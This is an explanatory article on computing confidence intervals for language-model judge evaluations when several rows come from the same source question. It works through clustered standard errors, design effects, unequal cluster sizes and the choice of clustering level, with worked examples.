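# Confidence intervals for language-model judges when several rows come from the same source question

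## Why judge evaluations have several rows per source

A language-model judge grades the output of other models. It receives one or two pieces of text and an instruction about what to decide, and it returns a label, a score or a preference. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because a simple program can't check open-ended answers such as essays and summaries against an answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and described three forms of it: picking the better of two answers, scoring a single answer, and grading with a reference solution.

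The rows in a judge evaluation are usually not independent pieces of evidence, because several can come from the same question. The standard formulas for a confidence interval, a range of plausible values around a score, assume that they are independent. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes that were not ties, compared with 81% agreement between one human and another. The 85% comes from 859 votes on only 80 questions. A judge that misreads a question is likely to get several of the votes on it wrong, and in that case the 859 votes provide less evidence than 859 independent votes would.

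A *row* is one line of evaluation data, such as a judge's verdict marked for whether it agrees with a human label. A *source* is the question, prompt, document or topic that one or more rows come from.

Several rows per source occur in two kinds of study, and both raise the same statistical problem. The first kind tests the judge itself. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human preferences between pairs of answers in seven languages, so each row records whether a judge agreed with the human. The second kind takes the judge as given and uses it to score models. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote research proposals from the same 200 small sets of papers. A judge that was not one of the four picked the better proposal in each pair, so each row records which model won.

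### How one question becomes many rows

Collecting another answer to an existing question is usually easier than writing another good question, so researchers collect several answers per question. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well models compose text, had human annotators rate 1,800 texts, nine model-written texts for each of 200 instructions. Comparing answers in pairs can add more rows, because *k* answers form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, which is six pairs for four answers, ten for five, and 36 for nine. Mikhailov and colleagues used five answers to each instruction and had 2,205 pairs from 243 instructions after their annotators rejected some comparisons. Each of the five answers appears in four of the ten pairs, so a judge that overrates one wordy answer can get four rows wrong.

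Many judges also favour the answer shown first. The usual check is to show each pair twice with the answers swapped, which doubles the number of rows without adding new text. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* kept their verdict after the swap in only 64.8% of comparisons on average, so the second row adds some information, but both rows still compare the same two answers. Wang and colleagues ran 1,200 pairs in both orders, combined the 2,400 verdicts into 1,200 cases, and warned that counting the two orders as independent "would double the apparent sample".

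Swapping the order of a pair can even make the scores on its two rows negatively correlated. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) turned 250 pairs of passages into 500 rows this way, and 130 pairs of responses into 260. They point out that a judge that always answers "A" then scores exactly 50%. Such a judge is right once and wrong once on every pair, so it would score 50% on any set of questions, and an interval that treated its rows as independent would report uncertainty where there is none.

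Some researchers also ask a judge the same question more than once, because its answer may change. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tests this on 29 tasks in ten categories. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the judge Qwen 3 gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, the 80-question set of Zheng and colleagues. Other judges barely vary. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent Claude Haiku identical prompts about the accuracy of 250 statements, it repeated its verdict every time, so the repeat rows added no information about its accuracy.

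The same team reworded the instruction without changing the text being judged, and ran each wording twice, giving four verdicts per item. On average, rewording lowered a judge's agreement with itself by about 18 percentage points more than repetition alone did when the task was to rate a summary's coherence, and by about 3 points more when it was to choose the more relevant of two passages. Reworded rows can therefore add more information than plain repeats, depending on the task, though they still come from one item.

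Having several people label the same response can also add rows. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research-integrity norms, three annotators each labelled the same 997 responses. Scoring a judge against each annotator separately would give 2,991 rows, but most of the extra rows would be duplicates because all three annotators agreed on 88.3% of the responses. The researchers instead compared each judge with the majority label.

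These multipliers compound in *PRIMEAPE*, where annotators judged every pair on five criteria, from relevance to safety. One instruction with ten pairs therefore yields 50 human labels, and the whole benchmark has 11,025. Twenty of the instructions also appear in six other languages, and each of those twenty can account for up to 70 pairs and 350 labels. The 243 instructions come from 125 English originals, so an analyst has to choose whether to count each translation as its own unit or group it with its original.

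Rows from the same question are often correlated because they share its difficulty. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with a pair of answers shown in both orders. The wrong answers misled GPT-4, and it accepted one in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had first worked out independently, the failures fell to 3 of 20. This kind of difficulty can affect every row from a question.

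### Standard errors, intervals and the bootstrap

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) works through the case of a model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right. If each new question has an even chance of being one the model can answer, the number right will vary from one set of 100 to the next with a standard deviation of 5. The *standard error* of the score, which is the typical distance between the score from one set and the score on an unlimited number of such questions, is then 5 percentage points. Another model's score of 52 is well within that distance, so it is not reliably better.

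A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*), so in this case it runs from about 40% to 60%. The "95%" describes the method rather than any single result. If a hundred teams each drew their own questions and computed their own interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the method works correctly. *Coverage* is the share of intervals that actually contain the true value. A method labeled 95% can have a coverage of 70%, and nobody could tell from one published interval.

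Such a shortfall in judge evaluations usually occurs because the rows are not *independent*. Two rows are independent when knowing the outcome of one does not help predict the other. Miller lists common ways that tests of models break this condition. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and the mathematics test MGSM puts the same 250 problems into several languages. Pooling repeated answers to one question also breaks independence. A *row-level interval* treats every row as an independent draw, while a *source-level interval* treats the sources as the independent draws.

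The *bootstrap* is another way to get an interval, using repeated resampling instead of a formula. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), which presents a medical benchmark of 639 questions, has a typical example. The computer draws 639 questions at random from the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does this 1,000 times, recalculating the accuracy on each set. The spread of the 1,000 results estimates how much the accuracy would vary across fresh samples, and the middle 95% of them can serve as the interval. For GPT-5.2, which scored 56.0% without access to reference documents, the interval ran from 52.3% to 59.9%.

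The ordinary bootstrap redraws rows, which is the same as redrawing questions only when each question supplies one row. Like the formula, it requires the rows to be independent. Bellibatlu and colleagues redraw whole items because, they write, redrawing rows "understates uncertainty". The size of the correction varies a good deal. For the research proposals, Wang and colleagues found that redrawing the 200 sets of papers instead of the 1,200 pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking of the four models unchanged.

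### Which questions an interval refers to

A confidence interval always describes some larger set that the data represent. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions, so the interval is about new questions like these. Someone else may care only about the exact questions in the test. In *New Report* (February 2026), the US standards agency NIST calls performance on the test's questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy."

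An interval for the exact questions tested is narrower than one that also covers new questions. A repeat of the study would use the same questions, so only the variation from run to run remains. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Every repeat scores exactly 50%, so there is no sampling error for that fixed set, yet a formula that treats the problems as a random sample still produces a wide interval. Similarly, if a judge never changes its verdict on the same text, and the answers and human labels are fixed, its agreement rate on those answers has no sampling error.

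Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the error in row-level intervals, which treat every row as independent. Their scores come from automatic tests of computer code rather than from a judge, but the data have the same layout, with each model attempting 99 programming problems five times. For the typical model, the interval from pooling all 495 results was 2.05 times too narrow for estimating performance on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for estimating performance on the same 99 problems. Both errors arose because, on average, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Extra runs therefore added little information about problems in general, and the score on this particular set hardly changed from run to run.

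Researchers differ on which target should be the default. Wang thinks a specific set of questions is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. Ye accepts it in more cases, including any report on a fixed published benchmark and any comparison of two models on the same problems. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, design their method around a finite set of questions. For tests of judges, Wang's position seems the better fit most of the time, because people almost always test a judge in order to rely on it where human labels are missing, and that calls for the wider interval.

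No formula determines how broadly to interpret "questions like these". Zheng and colleagues wrote the MT-Bench questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories. Mikhailov and colleagues also picked most of their English instructions by hand, and preferred ones that need no specialist knowledge to assess. Neither set is a random sample from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the same about their own problems, and call it an "idealisation" to treat them as a sample from a population. A source-level interval accounts for chance variation in which questions of the tested kind were chosen, but it doesn't show how well a judge would handle legal contracts, for example, if the test contained none.

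### Forty verdicts on ten questions

Judge A is an invented example small enough to check by hand. It gives four verdicts on each of ten questions, and each verdict either agrees or disagrees with a human label. The four verdicts might be on four candidate answers, or on two pairs of answers, each shown in both orders. The counts could be the same either way.

| Question | Verdicts | Agreeing with humans | Share agreeing |
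|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| **All** | **40** | **28** | **70%** |

The verdicts appear to cluster by question. If all 40 were independent, each with a 70% chance of agreeing with the human, all four verdicts on a given question would agree with the human with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, and all four would disagree with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.01. We would then expect two or three of the ten questions to be all right or all wrong, but five are. With only ten questions, chance alone would produce five or more about one time in thirteen, so the table is only weak evidence of a shared cause.

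Judge A's 70% is based on 40 rows, four for each of 10 questions. The effective sample size would be 10 if the four verdicts on a question were always all correct or all wrong, and 40 if they were independent. Judge A's is somewhere in between, and the closer it is to 10, the wider the confidence interval.

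## How shared sources change the standard error

To find how many independent verdicts Judge A's 40 are equivalent to, we need the variance of an average, which is the square of its standard error.

### Own variance and cross-products

Suppose a judge gives two verdicts, each scored 1 if it agrees with the human and 0 if it doesn't, and each score has variance σ². If the scores are independent, their average has variance σ²/2, because the errors partly cancel. If the scores always match, the second adds no information and the variance stays at σ². If one verdict agrees with the human exactly when the other doesn't, the average is always one half and its variance is zero.

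*Covariance* expresses this difference as a number. It is positive when two rows tend to fall on the same side of the average, negative when they tend to fall on opposite sides, and zero when they are independent. For *n* rows, the general rule is

variance of the average = (1/*n*²) × (sum of the rows' own variances + sum of the covariances between different rows),

where the second sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. The row-level formula keeps only the first sum. If the sources are independent draws, rows from different sources have zero covariance, so the second sum needs to include only pairs of rows from the same source.

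Miller estimates both sums from the data with a *clustered standard error*, a method from the social sciences. Writing *s*ᵢ for the score on row *i* and *s̄* for the overall average, the formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE²(row-level) + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different rows in the same cluster. Each term is a *cross-product*, the deviation of one row from the average multiplied by the deviation of another. There is also a shortcut: add up the deviations within each source, square each total, sum the squares and divide by *n*².

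Judge A's average is 0.7, so a verdict that agrees with the human has a deviation of 0.3 and one that disagrees has −0.7. The first two columns of sums below are for a single question of each type, and the last row adds up all ten questions.

| Verdicts agreeing | Number of questions | Squared deviations | Cross-products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 4 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 1.44 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 0.76 | −0.72 | 0.04 |
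| 2 of 4 | 1 | 1.16 | −0.52 | 0.64 |
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 3.24 |
| 0 of 4 | 1 | 1.96 | 5.88 | 7.84 |
| **All ten questions** | **10** | **8.40** | **9.20** | **17.60** |

The squared deviations alone give 8.40/40² = 0.00525, whose square root is the row-level standard error, 0.072. Adding the cross-products gives 17.60/40² = 0.011 and a standard error of 0.105. Question 10, where the judge got every row wrong, contributes 7.84 of the 17.60, so the result depends heavily on that question.

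The standard error of 0.105 is still slightly too small because the deviations are measured from the average of the same ten questions, which makes them smaller than deviations from the true value would be. The usual correction multiplies the variance by *G*/(*G* − 1), where *G* is the number of sources. Here that is 10/9, which raises the source-level standard error to 0.111. Because every question has four verdicts, the ordinary standard error of the ten percentages in Judge A's table is exactly the same.

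With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the row-level interval runs from 56% to 84% and the source-level interval from 48% to 92%. Only the second includes 50%. (With ten questions, 1.96 is itself too small, so even the second interval is somewhat too narrow.)

### The design effect

When every source has the same number of rows, the variance formula becomes much simpler. Let each of the *n* rows have variance σ², let each source have *m* rows, and let any two rows from one source have correlation ρ. Their covariance is then ρσ². Each row has *m* − 1 partners in its source, so the covariances add up to *n*(*m* − 1)ρσ², and

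variance of the average = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for independent rows. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, the true variance divided by the variance that independent rows would give. The term comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish (1965), and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies it to texts grouped by author. The standard error is proportional to the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 doubles the width of the interval.

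The *effective sample size* is the number of rows divided by the design effect. Judge A's design effect is 0.111²/0.072², or about 2.3, so the 40 verdicts give about as much information as 17 independent ones. Solving 1 + 3ρ = 2.3 gives a within-source correlation of roughly 0.4, though ten questions are too few to estimate it precisely.

To see how much ρ matters, suppose a judge agrees with humans on 80% of 600 rows, six from each of 100 questions. The row-level interval is the score plus or minus 3.2 percentage points, whatever the value of ρ. For each value of ρ, the table gives the correct half-width and how often the row-level interval would contain the true value.

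| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Correct half-width | Coverage of the row-level interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 600 | 3.2 points | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 400 | 3.9 points | 89% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 240 | 5.1 points | 78% |
| 1 | 6.0 | 100 | 7.8 points | 58% |

At ρ = 1, the six rows from a question are worth exactly one.

Extra rows from the same questions soon add little. At ρ = 0.3, doubling the rows to twelve per question raises the effective sample size only from 240 to 279. More rows could never raise it above 333, because each source counts as at most 1/ρ independent rows. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, has 2,400 rows, 20 per prompt, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.258. The design effect is 5.90 and the effective sample size is 407, so the 20 rows from each prompt count as about 3.4 independent rows, which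 is near the 1/ρ limit.

The effective sample size describes precision and is not a literal count of observations. Analysts often put it into a formula for independent yes-or-no outcomes, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls a "first-order heuristic". Miller's formula avoids that step and does not require ρ to be the same in every source. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that Miller's formula still estimates the right variance when some reading passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't, whereas a model with one pooled correlation is only an approximation.

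### How large the effect is in practice

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, MGSM and RACE-H. DROP and MGSM are the reading and multilingual mathematics tests described earlier, and RACE-H is another reading test, with several questions per passage.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Questions per cluster | Row-level standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
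|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10.0 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give about the same precision as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H is roughly a third as long, but its questions are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones.

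DROP has both larger clusters, at 16 questions per passage, and a higher correlation. The design effects imply a ρ of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. Changing only DROP's correlation to match RACE-H's would lower its ratio from 3.05 to about 1.5, as would changing only its cluster size to RACE-H's three or so questions per passage.

Because the design effect depends on the product of *m* − 1 and ρ, even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are very large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, from the medical literature, gives the example of ρ = 0.01, where clustering multiplies the standard error by 1.04 with 10 observations per cluster, by 1.41 with 100 and by 3.31 with 1,000. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, with questions grouped into 14 subjects of about 859 each.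 For differences between models of neighbouring rank, the median correlation was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair of models it was 31.5, because most of the gap between them came from particular subjects. The individual estimates are rough because there are only 14 clusters.

Miller's 2024 figures are for models answering questions, so they don't measure how strongly a judge's errors cluster. A question may be easy for a judge but hard for the models it grades, or the reverse.

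More recent work on judges does find substantial correlation, mostly by asking several judges about the same item. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391. The design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.13, so nine votes on an item are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the set, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

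*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better answer. But ten votes still carried only as much information as 3.51 independent votes. In one sample of 100 pairs, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a result 2.03 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52, which is below the threshold. Across many such samples, the first method gave a significant result 79% of the time and the second 52%.

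These correlations are between different judges. A single judge's verdicts on several answers to one question could be more strongly or more weakly correlated, so neither number is a safe default for a study of such verdicts.

Simulations can check coverage directly because the true value is known. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated five judges comparing the same two responses to each prompt. Intervals that treated the judgments as independent contained the true win probability only 82.8% to 84.1% of the time, while intervals clustered by prompt did so 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. The shortfall was about the same with 10,000 judgments as with 1,000, because more data narrows both kinds of interval by the same proportion.

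Clustering corrects only the width of an interval. When Liu and colleagues left the judges' biases towards position, length and their own model family out of the analysis, the clustered intervals contained the true value 55.3% of the time in the smallest samples but 36.3% in the largest, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value as the samples grew.

### When the two intervals agree

With one row per source, *m* − 1 is zero, so there are no cross-products to add, and the row-level and source-level intervals are the same apart from small corrections. They are also nearly the same when most sources supply one row and a few supply two or three. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found this in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write their own prompts and choose between two models' answers. Prompts rarely repeat there, and allowing for correlation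 within prompts left the variance unchanged for the typical pair of models (median ratio 1.000).

The intervals also agree when ρ is close to zero, though how close it must be depends on the size of the clusters. With four rows per source, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard error by about 1.5%, which is negligible. A moderate correlation in small clusters has a noticeable effect. Anglin simulated an accurate classifier with about three texts per author and a correlation near 0.1, which implies a design effect of about 1.2. An ordinary bootstrap that resampled individual texts had an average coverage of about 92% instead of 95%.

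### When the source-level interval is narrower

If rows from one source tend to have opposite outcomes, the cross-products are negative, the design effect is below 1, and the row-level interval is too wide. The extreme case is a judge that always answers "A" when each pair is shown in both orders.

If every pair has one right and one wrong verdict, the two deviations are 0.5 and −0.5. Their squares add up to 0.5 and their cross-products, counted in both orders, add up to −0.5, so each pair contributes nothing to the variance and the source-level standard error is zero. The design effect is also zero, because *m* is 2 and ρ is −1, which gives 1 + (2 − 1) × (−1) = 0.

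For 250 pairs (500 rows), the row-level formula gives a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, and an interval from about 46% to 54%. But the score can't vary, so its actual standard error is zero, which doesn't indicate whether the judge is any good.

Some real judges come close to this. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgments on pairs shown in both orders. If a judge chose the first response 99% of the time in a test with two rows per pair, the true standard error would be about a fifth of the row-level standard error.

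Most judges are less extreme, and whether their correlation is negative depends on how often they reverse. When a judge picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different response each time, so one of its two verdicts agrees with the human and the other doesn't. Two independent verdicts, each with probability *p* of being right, would split this way with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *f* is the share of pairs on which the judge actually splits, then

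ρ = 1 − *f* / [2*p*(1 − *p*)].

The correlation is negative when splits are more common than the 2*p*(1 − *p*) expected by chance. That chance rate is never more than one half, so any judge with splits on more than half of its pairs has a negative correlation, however accurate it is.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports *f* for four judges comparing summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, the share of reversals ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in the less favourable of two prompt layouts. DeepSeek's two verdicts on a pair were therefore negatively correlated in that layout. The paper does not compare the verdicts with human labels, but if GPT-OSS-120b agreed with humans 70% of the time, the correlation between its two verdicts would be 1 − 0.24/0.42,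 or about 0.43. It would be negative only if agreement were above 86%.

Newer judges may reverse their verdicts less often when the order is swapped. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, whereas the judges in the study of summaries were released in 2024 and 2025. The less often a judge reverses, the closer ρ gets to 1, and the more the interval is understated by counting both orders as separate rows, up to a factor of 1.41.

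Negative correlation between the two orders also doesn't guarantee a narrower interval for the whole study. Each article in the study of summaries gave six pairs, and so twelve rows. Suppose the correlation is −0.15 between the two orders of a pair but 0.1 between rows from different pairs about the same article. Each row then has a correlation of −0.15 with one other row and 0.1 with ten others, an average of 0.077, and the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.077, or 1.85. The average can be used this way even when correlations differ within a cluster, as *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) explains for a related problem, the share of values above a threshold.

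A variance can't be negative, so 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ can't be either, and ρ must be at least −1/(*m* − 1). This minimum is −1 for two rows per source, −0.33 for four and −0.11 for ten. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the same minimum and note that it occurs when every cluster has an identical rate, which for a judge would mean getting the same number of verdicts right on every source question. *Properties and Deviations of Random Sums of Densely Dependent Random Variables* (2023) makes the more general point that when very many observations all depend on one another, their average correlation can hardly be negative.

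Some methods can't detect negative correlation. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) explains that ρ can be negative if defined as a correlation between two rows, but not if defined as the share of total variance between clusters. Anglin uses the second definition. The MMLU-Pro study calculates the correlation in a way that allows negative values, but replaces them with zero before computing the design effect. Either choice keeps the design effect from falling below 1, so the judge that always answers "A" would still get an interval at least as wide as the row-level one.

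### Unequal numbers of rows

The simple design effect assumes that every source has the same number of rows, *m*. The numbers often differ because annotators reject some comparisons or some questions have more answers than others. Anglin considers the average number of rows per source a reasonable substitute for *m*. Rutterford and colleagues warn that using the average understates the design effect, more so when the number of rows varies more between sources.

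The reason is that large sources contain more of the rows, and each of those rows has more partners. In a source of size *m*, there are *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so doubling the size roughly quadruples the number of cross-products. The correct replacement for *m* is the size of the source that a typical row belongs to, which is the sum of the squared source sizes divided by the total number of rows. Rutterford and colleagues write the same quantity as the average size multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the *coefficient of variation*, is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. The design effect becomes

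1 + [(1 + CV²) × average size − 1] × ρ.

In the example with 600 rows from 100 questions and ρ = 0.3, the design effect was 2.5 and the half-width 5.1 points when every question had six rows. If half the questions have two rows and half have ten, the average over questions is still six, but the average over rows is 8.7 because the larger questions contribute more rows. The design effect rises to 3.3 and the half-width to 5.8 points.

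A more uneven set gives a much wider interval. If 90 questions have two rows each and the other ten have 42 each, the average is still six rows per question, but the average weighted by rows is 30. The design effect is 9.7 and the half-width is 10 points. The score from the 600 rows is only as precise as one from about 62 independent rows, fewer than the number of questions. One verdict on each of the 100 questions would give a more precise score than all 600 together, because ten questions supply 70% of the rows in the average.

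Rutterford and colleagues recommend allowing for unequal sizes once CV exceeds 0.23. In these two examples it is 0.67 and 2.

Judge benchmarks can easily exceed that threshold. Suppose an analyst of the multilingual benchmark of Mikhailov and colleagues groups translations with their English originals, and the annotators reject no comparisons. Then 20 sources have 70 pairs each and the other 105 have ten each. The average is about 20 pairs per source, but it rises to about 44 when each source is weighted by its number of pairs. At ρ = 0.1, the simple formula gives a design effect of 2.9 with the unweighted average, but the correct figure is 5.3.

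The clustered standard error does not need this adjustment because it sums the actual cross-products within each source, however many there are. An analyst who has the data can use it directly. The formula with CV is mainly useful for planning a study or checking a published one that reports only its row and source counts.

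## Choosing which level to cluster on

An analyst can usually group the same rows in several ways, and the choice can change the standard error considerably. Suppose Judge A's ten questions come from five documents, two from each. Clustering by question gives a standard error of 0.111. Clustering by document gives 0.161 if questions 1 and 2 share a document, 3 and 4 share another, and so on, but 0.064 if question 1 shares a document with question 10, 2 with 9, and so on.

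All three calculations use the same verdicts, so the verdicts can't determine which level is right. That depends on how the researchers collected the data and what they want to claim from it. Five documents are too few to estimate either document-level figure reliably.

### From rows to topics

The first step is to list what each row came from, what that came from, and so on to the top level. In the relevance task of *JudgeSense*, a benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, each row is a verdict on two passages shown in one order. The two orders of a pair belong to the same item, and several items belong to one search topic. In the preference task, each row belongs to a pair of responses, each pair to an MT-Bench question, and each question to one of eight categories.

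The choice also depends on whether the researchers drew the units at each level from a much larger supply, so that another team would have ended up with different ones, or included every unit the claim covers. The 80 MT-Bench questions are a sample, because Zheng and colleagues could have written many others. The eight categories are the complete list, unless someone claims that a judge would do equally well in a ninth.

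The level to cluster on is the highest one where the units were drawn separately from a larger population and the claim is meant to cover units that were not drawn. That level is the question for the preference task and the topic for the relevance task. Clustering by topic also accounts for correlation at the levels below it, because the cross-products within a topic include those within each of its items.

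The same rows can need different clusters for different claims:

| Claim from the relevance task | Cluster on |
|---|---|
| These judges, on new topics | Topic |
| These judges, on new passages for the same topics | Item, within each topic |
| New judges, on the same items | The company that trained the judge |
| New judges, on new topics | Both company and topic |

How the items were written can add a clustering level that is easy to miss. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) put 225 short scenarios to twenty language models, usually 30 times each, to measure the models' cultural values. They treat the scenario as the unit, since pooling the runs would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small. Their seven themes are a complete set by design, so a claim about those themes needs no clustering by theme. But experts first accepted 91 scenarios, which were then used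 as seed prompts to generate the rest. Scenarios generated from the same seed may resemble each other, in which case the seed is a level above the scenario.

### Sampling or correlation

This procedure follows an argument from economics by Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023). In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, they argue that whether to cluster depends on how units are sampled and treatments are assigned, not on whether units are correlated within groups. Their simplest case is an average over people drawn at random from a population. The ordinary standard error is correct here because each person is an independent draw, even though people in the same state may have similar incomes. Clustering by state would widen the interval unnecessarily.

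Suppose a team tests a judge on 1,000 conversations drawn at random from millions in a log. The team has no reason to cluster by subject, even if the judge does better on coding than on cooking. If the team had instead picked 20 subjects and taken 50 conversations from each, it would have to cluster by subject, because another 20 subjects could have given a different score. The two data sets might look alike, which is why Abadie and colleagues say that evidence of clustered sampling has to come from outside the sample.

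Clustering when it isn't needed can make confidence intervals too wide. In the 2017 version of their paper, Abadie and colleagues simulated ten million people in 100 groups, with a treatment that raised the outcome by 1 in half the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half. They randomly sampled individuals and randomly assigned the treatment to individuals, not to whole groups. In one sample of about 100,000 people, the ordinary standard error was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100. Over 10,000 repeated samples, the ordinary intervals had accurate coverage, while the clustered ones were much too wide.

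When a study compares two conditions, the level to cluster on depends on how researchers assigned them. If they randomly give each question one of two judge prompts, all rows from a question share its prompt, so the comparison needs clustering by question. This holds even if the questions are the only ones of interest, because a different random assignment would have put different questions under each prompt.

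The usual clustered formula also assumes that the groups in the sample are a small share of all the groups that matter. If *q* is that share, Abadie and colleagues show that the true variance of an estimated treatment effect is

*q* × (variance if the sample included every group) + (1 − *q*) × (clustered variance).

"When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?" estimates the link between college attendance and earnings among 2.6 million Americans, with the states, Washington, DC and Puerto Rico as 52 clusters. The ordinary standard error is 0.0012 and the clustered one is 0.0269, but the paper's corrected figure is 0.0035 because the data include every cluster. The correction depends on *q*, the share of all clusters that were sampled. For a judge that people will use on new documents, *q* is close to zero, so the usual clustered formula is appropriate. For a claim restricted to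 MT-Bench's eight categories, *q* is 1 at the category level.

The opposing habit is to cluster wherever rows are correlated. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe two rules of thumb that follow from it: clustering at the coarsest feasible level, or at whichever level gives the largest standard error. Both rules guard against clustering too finely, which produces false positives, and more of them as rows are added to the same groups. But MacKinnon et al. also warn that coarse clustering can produce false positives and waste data when there are few groups. For Judge A, the largest-standard-error rule would mean clustering by document under one pairing of the questions and by question under the other, although the sampling was the same.

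Formal tests can compare a fine clustering level with a coarse one, but they can miss real correlation at the coarse level. An analyst who then clusters at the fine level gets an interval that is too narrow. The theory behind the formulas does not help with the choice. It almost always assumes that the clusters are known, according to *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023).

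For most judge benchmarks, the two approaches lead to the same clustering level, because the builders gathered documents or questions and then made several items from each. They lead to different levels for fixed categories and random samples from logs. In those cases the sampling argument is better, because it ties the interval to the claim. But benchmark builders rarely draw anything at random, so how the data were sampled is partly a matter of interpretation. Unexpected correlation within a group is therefore still a useful sign that the analyst may have left out a level.

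### Items within documents and topics

*JudgeSense* is a good test of how much the clustering level matters because Bellibatlu and colleagues tried several. It has 880 items in four tasks and results from 25 judges. Its main measure is the loss from rewording, which is the drop in a judge's agreement with itself beyond what repetition alone causes. They clustered by item in most of the analysis, then recomputed the intervals for the average loss across judges by resampling the source records behind the items.

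| Task | Items | Source records | Items per record | Average loss | 95% interval by record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | 92 documents | 2.7 | 17.9 points | 16.7 to 19.1 |
| Factuality | 250 | 125 question records | 2.0 | 5.8 points | 4.9 to 6.7 |
| Preference | 130 | 68 MT-Bench questions | 1.9 | 5.2 points | 4.0 to 6.6 |
| Relevance | 250 | 50 topics | 5.0 | 3.8 points | 3.0 to 4.6 |

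Clustering by record instead of by item widened no interval by more than 0.2 percentage points and changed no conclusion. But the relevance interval is only 1.6 points wide, so an increase of 0.2 points would be about 14%. With five items per topic, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 at most between items on the same topic. For factuality, with only two items per record, the same limit would allow a correlation of nearly 0.3. The small change in the intervals therefore doesn't show that items from one record were independent.

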